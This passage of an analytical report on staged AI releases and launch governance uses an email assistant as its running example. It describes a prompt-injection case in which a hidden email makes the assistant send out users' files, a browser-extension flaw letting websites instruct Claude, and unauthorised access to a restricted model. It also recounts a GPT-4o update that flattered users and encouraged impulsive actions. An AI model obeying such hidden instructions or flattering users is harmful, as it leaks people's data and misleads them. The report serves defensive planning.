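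Landolt and colleagues estimate that an attacker with Mythos Preview has a 31% chance per round of finding a flaw and a 26% chance of building an exploit. A step with probability p of succeeding in each round takes 1/p rounds on average, so the two steps take 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 rounds. A defender with the same AI model has chances of 31%, 31% and 37% for finding, patching and testing, and needs one more round to ship, for a total of about 10.2, so the attacker usually finishes first. An attacker who has only Opus 4.6 needs about 11.7 rounds, so the defender usually ships first.

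In Landolt and colleagues' model, the best window before a public release of Mythos Preview is 24 rounds when there are two flaws. Compared with an immediate public release, this lowers attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27, or by about a fifth, and raises the defender's welfare by 3.48, where 1 is the damage from one round of attack before anyone has the patch. The model subtracts 0.05 from the laboratory's payoff for each round of delay, or 1.2 in total, so the payoff rises by about 2.3. With a single flaw, the best window is 12 rounds.

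Defenders gain little from better AI models when attackers get them at the same time. Moving both sides from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to Mythos Preview raises attack frequency from 0.27 to 0.34 and leaves the defender's welfare almost unchanged.

These results depend on estimated rather than measured probabilities. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate the probabilities from benchmark results and other published evidence. When they varied the estimates at random, a head start was still best in 80% to 95% of trials. This is a useful check on disagreement within the panel, but the five simulated experts may share the same mistake because they are all the same model.

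The case for having a window is more certain than its length. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on the cost of delay, so they chose a value from the range in which an intermediate window is best. A higher cost shortens the window. They treat a round as seven days, based on the software industry's average of 63 days to fix a flaw, which makes 24 rounds about 168 days. They acknowledge that nobody has validated this conversion against a real rollout. It also allows each side only one attempt at one step per week, which seems slow for AI systems that can search many files at once.

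The game also leaves out rival laboratories. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar AI models within six to 12 months. Once a rival releases one without good safeguards, the first laboratory can no longer preserve the defenders' lead by waiting. The game treats all defenders as a single player with immediate access, whereas Glasswing began with about 50 organisations. It also doesn't include a restricted public release like that of Fable 5, which came out 63 days after the Glasswing announcement with filters limiting its hacking abilities.

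The game is of little use to the email company, whose assistant does not make anyone a better hacker. Its customers cannot use early access to patch the hidden-email flaw, because only the company can change the product.

### What the company needs before the first stage

The company needs monitoring that can detect attacks, since victims won't report a leak they can't see. It should record every file that leaves a mailbox, where the file went and what the assistant had just read. If monitoring catches one leak in ten, the company has an 88% chance of catching at least one during a rollout with 20 leaks, but only a 19% chance during a rollout with two. Engineers can measure the detection rate by sending harmless imitation attacks to test accounts without warning the staff who watch the logs.

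A limited launch also needs a rollback that works. Besides switching off the assistant's screen, the rollback should stop any tasks running in the background and remove any permission the assistant has to open customers' mail. The team should rehearse and time the whole shutdown, and know which earlier version it would restore.

Fast rollback helps little without fast detection. Suppose that after the full launch, an attacker reaches 1,000 mailboxes per hour and the attack works 0.2% of the time, causing two leaks per hour. If staff notice the attack after 24 hours and need another hour to shut the tool down, about 50 leaks will occur. Cutting the shutdown time to a minute would prevent about two of them, while noticing the attack within an hour would prevent 46.

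Finally, the company should decide in advance what would justify widening access and what would reverse it. Anthropic wanted attack rates "much closer to zero" before it expanded the Chrome pilot, a goal that leaves plenty of room for argument when a launch date is near. The email company could write something more definite:

| Stage | Widen access when | Go back if |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 volunteers, no outgoing files | Monitoring catches 18 of 20 imitation attacks, and a rehearsed shutdown takes less than an hour | Any private data leaves a mailbox without the user's approval |
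| Whole organisations with 10,000 users in total, no outgoing files | Four weeks pass without a leak, and new attacks by hired testers fail | A leak occurs, or monitoring misses more than two of 20 imitation attacks |
| All users, outgoing files only with approval | The final stage | A tester or attacker gets around the approval |

The second stage needs hired testers because four weeks without a detected leak is weak evidence that the product is secure. A four-week trial with 10,000 users covers 40,000 user-weeks. By the rule of three, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 0.0075% per user each week, or 75 leaks a week among a million users. The rate could be higher still if monitoring missed some leaks or if attackers are less interested in the trial than they will be in the finished product.

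### How staged releases fail

As with OpenClaw, attackers may ignore the email assistant until it becomes popular. A serious flaw in the Chrome extension came to light after Anthropic had widened access. A researcher at Koi Security found that any website could give Claude instructions as if the user had typed them, without a click, according to The Hacker News (2026). BeyondMachines dates the report to 26 December 2025, four months after the pilot began. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw, which was in the software around the model, so measuring the model's attack success rate would not have revealed it. A bug bounty that covers the trial can attract some of the attackers it would otherwise lack, provided engineers can fix the flaws they find.

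Unauthorised users can also get into a restricted release, as they did on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They belonged to a private online forum, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). One member worked for a contractor to Anthropic, and the group guessed where the model was from leaked information about the company's past practices. Fortune (2026) reports that the group was still using the model when Bloomberg revealed the access two weeks later, although apparently not for cyberattacks.

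That episode also casts doubt on monitoring. hugobowne's third-party summary of the model's system card, in *Project Glasswing*, describes classifiers that monitor trusted partners for misuse but don't block it. This system depends on someone noticing when a user is not a trusted partner. If each organisation with access had an independent 1% chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. In the game described by Landolt and colleagues, a leak would give the attacker the new AI model early while the delay continued to hurt the laboratory.

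A preview can also last so long that the label becomes an excuse. The Chrome extension was open to very many people months before its general release. Diario TI's *Anthropic abre Claude in Chrome a todos sus planes pagos* (2026) found that Anthropic's help centre and the Chrome store still called it a beta the day after that release. A beta label may persuade careful users to keep sensitive accounts away from a product, but it doesn't make attacks less effective. The email company should cap the number of users in its preview and set an end date, after which it must either meet the conditions for widening access or close the preview.

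Staging stops working once a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer can't monitor or switch off copies that other people run. The developer can still run the model on its own servers for a few months first, but before anyone can download the weights, it has to finish every stage that might change its decision to publish them.

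## Who decides, under what pressure and under what rules

A plan to widen or reverse a release needs someone with the authority to carry it out. At the email company, the testers have a working attack, the product manager wants to launch and the chief executive has promised a customer a date. A launch gate settles beforehand who decides. It is a required approval with stated conditions, and a named person or body can refuse to give it.

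### Taking the hidden email through a launch gate

The tester's report comes first and should let a colleague repeat the attack. It identifies the build, includes the hostile email and records how often the attack worked, such as 3 times in 20 tries.

Someone then rates the flaw against a written bar. On Microsoft's scale for AI systems, the leak could be Critical or Important. In its guidance on the Security Development Lifecycle, its process for building secure software, Microsoft tells teams to set a "bug bar" at the start of a project and never relax it. The example in the guidance is a bar that allows no known Critical or Important vulnerabilities at release. That bar would block the email assistant under either rating, but if it blocked only Critical flaws, the launch could depend on which rating the leak received.

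The product's owner now has until a set deadline to fix the flaw, remove the feature, dispute the rating or ask for an exception. If the owner and the security reviewer can't agree, someone more senior decides. In Microsoft's process, a security adviser who is not satisfied cannot approve the release, and the team must either meet the requirement or ask executive management to decide.

The gate ends with a written refusal or a written risk acceptance. For the email assistant, an acceptance might look like this:

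| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Finding | A hidden instruction made the assistant send out files on 3 of 20 tries |
| Rating | Critical |
| Decision | Launch with outgoing files switched off |
| Risk accepted | A hostile email may still make a summary misleading |
| Accepted by | The chief executive |
| Expires | 30 days after launch, or at once if an attacker gets any data out |

The last entry matters because the facts behind a decision to accept a risk can change. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers severe risks from its most capable models, requires a written justification for accepting a risk, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification "may no longer hold". A company that writes down such conditions can end its acceptance early without rearguing the whole decision.

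### How launch gates fail

A team under pressure can argue down a flaw's rating faster than it can fix the flaw. It may claim that the attack is unrealistic or that a user would notice it. Such claims are sometimes right, so a launch gate has to allow appeals. But the person who lowers a rating should not report to the person who wants to launch, and should record the new evidence that justified the change.

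Exceptions can also become permanent. If a flaw has a 1% chance of being exploited each week, a 30-day exception carries about a 4% chance of exploitation. Renewing the exception for a year raises that to about 41%, although nobody agreed to a risk that large. Each month without an incident makes the next renewal easier to approve.

The best-known example of repeated waivers is NASA's space shuttle programme. After seals in a booster rocket were damaged in 1985, managers placed a formal constraint on further launches. They then waived it before every flight, including Challenger's last in January 1986, in which seven people died. To prevent repeated waivers, the email company could allow only one renewal and require someone more senior to sign it.

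A gate is also weak if the launching team assesses its own work. A separate group has less reason to excuse a flaw, but companies can reorganise such groups. *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that in late July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which had assessed the most serious risks from the company's models. Other teams took over its work on biological and cyber risks, and OpenAI kept the team's framework. The change could bring assessors closer to the engineers who fix problems, but it removes a group whose only job was to think about the worst cases.

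Staff who think a rating is wrong need a way to report it without going through their managers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which governs catastrophic risks from its models, lets employees anonymously report possible violations of the policy. They can choose among several recipients, including an executive outside the chain of command of the officer who runs the policy. If a report concerns that officer, the choices must include a board member. A small company could do the same by giving testers one director's contact details.

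### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how the launch review went wrong, though the failure was in the model's behaviour, not its security.

The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, so the testers had no score to weigh against the good results. OpenAI launched the update and later called that the wrong decision.

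The update reached users on 25 April. The updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours.

More of the same testing would not have helped, because the trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the measurements look good.

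The email company could adopt a similar rule for security. If a tester reports that the assistant did something strange, the report blocks the launch until someone explains the behavior. To keep vague worries from delaying the launch indefinitely, the company could give the tester three days to find a way to reproduce the behavior, after which the security lead must decide whether to close the report.

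### Deadlines, shortcuts and surveys

A 2020 review of the literature by Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues found that time pressure tends to make software work faster but lower its quality. In a controlled experiment in 2014, however, Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues had 54 people review software requirements and write test cases, with and without time pressure. Those under pressure worked more efficiently, with no statistically significant loss of effectiveness. The researchers concluded that moderate pressure for short periods can help with well-structured work. This result transfers poorly to a security review, because searching for an unknown flaw in an AI assistant is not well structured.

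Robert Austin's 2001 paper *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* explains why a later deadline may not stop developers from taking shortcuts. In his mathematical model, developers care about quality but fear that missing a deadline will hurt their careers, so some take shortcuts that managers can't see. A little extra time doesn't always stop this, because a developer who is still running late has even more reason to hide it when colleagues are finishing on time. If a deadline is so tight that almost everyone misses it, missing it carries little stigma and the shortcuts can disappear. Few companies would want to try that on a real launch, so a safer lesson is to keep testers' careers from depending on the launch date.

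These studies came from universities. The widely quoted surveys on shipping vulnerable code come from companies that sell tools to find it:

| Survey | Who paid | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise Strategy Group, 2020 | Veracode | 48% of organisations regularly released vulnerable code, and 31% did so occasionally |
| *Future of AppSec*, 2025 | Checkmarx | 81% of organisations knowingly released vulnerable code |

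In the Veracode survey, 54% of those who released vulnerable code did it to meet a critical deadline and planned to fix the flaws later. About half considered the flaws very low risk, and 45% had found them too late in the release cycle. Respondents could give more than one reason.

The surveys are fair evidence that companies commonly ship flaws knowingly, but they don't show how often doing so is a mistake. Their headline numbers count a company that released a minor flaw after a careful review the same as one that ignored a working attack. Both sponsors also benefit from alarming figures.

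### Who can stop a launch at the largest laboratories

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for severe risks such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. OpenAI's governance framework covers risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The risk of a leak from an email assistant would normally fall far below that threshold, so it would be handled in ordinary product review. But a company that rents a model depends on its supplier's launch decisions as well as its own.

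| Developer | Who approves a launch | What a rival's conduct can change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Management, after advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Risk from rivals can help justify going ahead, but strong safeguards at all relevant rivals can oblige Anthropic to match them or wait |
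| Google DeepMind | A corporate governance body, which reviews the safety case | Adoption of the safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |

The OpenAI row describes OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which appears to be the latest published version. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the advisory group only makes recommendations. The board can reverse management's decision. Any adjustment OpenAI makes after a rival's release must not raise the overall level of risk, and OpenAI has promised to announce it publicly. OpenAI would judge the effect on overall risk itself, so the strength of this condition depends on that judgement.

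A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the framework's 2025 structure more sensible than the old one, but objected that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance. It concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This is a serious weakness in a framework meant to control launches, because a requirement for adequate safeguards can do little to block a launch until someone defines "adequate".

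OpenAI is now rewriting its Preparedness Framework. In August 2026 it said its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in the framework, which largely dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a safety review before a model advances to each new stage, with oversight by a board committee. Reviews at several stages are better than a single review before launch, when stopping is most expensive.

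The Google DeepMind row follows the company's Frontier Safety Framework as published in February 2025. A September 2025 revision extended some safety-case reviews to large internal deployments. The framework's clause about other developers is the least demanding of the three, because it doesn't specify what a rival must have done before Google can hold back a safeguard.

### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

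Anthropic's earlier policy was stricter about pausing. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the original version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability.

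On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced that with a version that separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would no longer be able to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

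Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told *Time* that the change was evidence that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Tying safety to rivals' behaviour creates a further difficulty, because if every developer reasons that it can't pause alone, they may all continue even though each would have accepted a pause that bound everyone.

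Anthropic's argument is strongest when a less careful rival is close behind and customers would move to it. It is weaker for a delay of a few weeks, which would rarely end a company's ability to do research. The old promise also had a weakness, because a company that promises an unlimited pause may redefine the threshold when the time comes to pause, and outsiders could find that harder to detect than a condition stated openly.

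The current text, version 3.4 of July 2026, still requires a delay in two situations. In one, Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic must match them. Both requirements depend on information about competitors that Anthropic may not have. When the lead among top models changes about every seven weeks, Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence of a lasting lead.

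Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors. If a comparison with rivals' risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report. The policy has no rule for resolving a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer.

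This became a practical question in November. A model counts as highly capable if it crosses a threshold for automating AI research. One way to cross it is for AI to help double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two did before. If the effective scale of training normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold at double the pace.

Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic disclosed in a share filing on 10 November that it had met this threshold "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, Anthropic had judged in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet it, though with some uncertainty. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. But the two judgements leave it unclear when the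 duties attached to a highly capable model begin. Those duties include an outside review of any risk report that covers such a model and omits important information. The reviewers can publish their disagreement but cannot block a launch.

Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and it presented its November training delay as voluntary. Business Today reports that Amodei considers such voluntary commitments insufficient and wants regulators to be able to stop the training or deployment of models that fail safety requirements. Such a law would answer Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, because its rivals would have to obey it too. The June order against Fable 5 suggests that regulators with this power would also need agreed standards of evidence.

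### What the law adds

Three recent laws affect the decision, but they cover different products and different kinds of harm.

| Law | Date | Which AI products | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Software and connected devices sold in the EU, including apps, browsers and coding tools that users install | Report exploited flaws; sell nothing with known exploitable vulnerabilities |
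| EU Product Liability Directive | Products put on the market after 9 December 2026 | Software of any kind, including AI that runs on the maker's servers | Compensate people for certain harms from a defective product |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | Report critical safety incidents to the state |

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to setting a legal condition for launch. If the email assistant has a phone app or browser extension, the Act covers that software and the remote processing it needs to work. The Act generally doesn't cover a service that people use only through a website. It also doesn't cover free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, so a project like OpenClaw might not have the duties that a paid competitor would.

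A maker that learns of active exploitation must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. It must submit a final report within 14 days of having a fix. These duties also apply to products already on sale. The testers' email would not trigger them, because nobody has used it against a customer, but the first real theft would.

From December 2027, a maker may not put a covered product on the market with a known exploitable vulnerability, one that an attacker could use under practical conditions. The hidden email appears to meet that definition, so a signed risk acceptance would no longer be enough to allow a launch. The maximum fine is €15m or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

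Prompt injection makes this rule hard to apply. Taken literally, it could ban every assistant that reads strangers' messages, since experts expect each one to be vulnerable to some attack. The Act ties its requirements to a risk assessment of the product, so regulators could distinguish a specific working attack from a general weakness. Until regulators or courts settle the question, a company is safer removing the route by which data escapes than arguing that the model usually resists attacks.

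The Product Liability Directive makes some consequences of a launch more expensive, though it doesn't forbid one. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The directive covers death, injury, property damage and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for work. It does not cover a breach of privacy on its own. The directive could apply if a hostile email made an AI assistant delete someone's family photographs, but if the assistant sent them to a stranger instead, the victim would need to rely on another law, such as data protection law.

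Companies have a reason not to write down a risk acceptance, since it could help a claimant prove the defect, but avoiding records is a poor strategy. A court can order a maker to disclose relevant evidence, and if the maker doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. Engineers can also learn from the written decision which flaw to watch.

SB 53 would not apply to the email company, which trains no large model, but it may apply to the company's supplier. A developer covered by the law must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include catastrophic harm, and injury or death resulting from loss of control of a model or theft of its weights, but not ordinary data leaks.

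SB 53 also requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. OpenAI has designated its governance framework to meet this requirement, and keeps the Preparedness Framework as its own statement of practice. Anthropic also handles its legal duties in separate documents. Breaching either company's better-known voluntary policy therefore does not automatically violate SB 53.

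### A security veto or an executive decision

The best argument for giving the head of security a veto is that executives hear more about the costs of delay than about the costs of a breach. The sales team can name the customer it will lose, while the people whose files might leak are strangers and may never learn what happened. In the earlier example, an exploit would cost the company $30m and its users $90m, while each week of delay would cost the company $0.5m and its users $1m. If the hazard is 1.5% a week and the repair takes four weeks, launching costs the company an expected $1.8m and waiting costs it $2m, so an executive who counts only the company's money will launch. Once users' losses are included, launching costs an expected $7.2m and waiting costs $6m, so a veto could correct that decision.

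The best argument for letting an executive decide is that somebody has to weigh both sides. A head of security takes the blame for a breach but seldom gets credit for a timely launch, so refusing is the safest choice for their career. At a hazard of 1% a week, and counting only the company's money, a veto would cost an expected $0.8m more than launching. If such vetoes are common, teams may hide their products from security staff or consult them too late. Executives can also be persuaded by good evidence. OpenAI, for example, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns.

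The two arguments apply to different flaws. The email company should let its security lead veto a launch over any flaw covered by a short written rule, such as one that lets an attacker take private data without the user's approval. The company has to write the rule before anyone knows which launch it will stop. The chief executive should decide what to do about all other flaws, after reading the security lead's advice in the lead's own words.

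The chief executive can still dismiss the security lead, so no veto in a private company is absolute. The company can discourage overrides by requiring the chief executive to sign each one personally and send it to the board the same day with the security lead's objection attached. An executive who believes the risk is worth taking can still launch, but can't later claim that nobody raised it.
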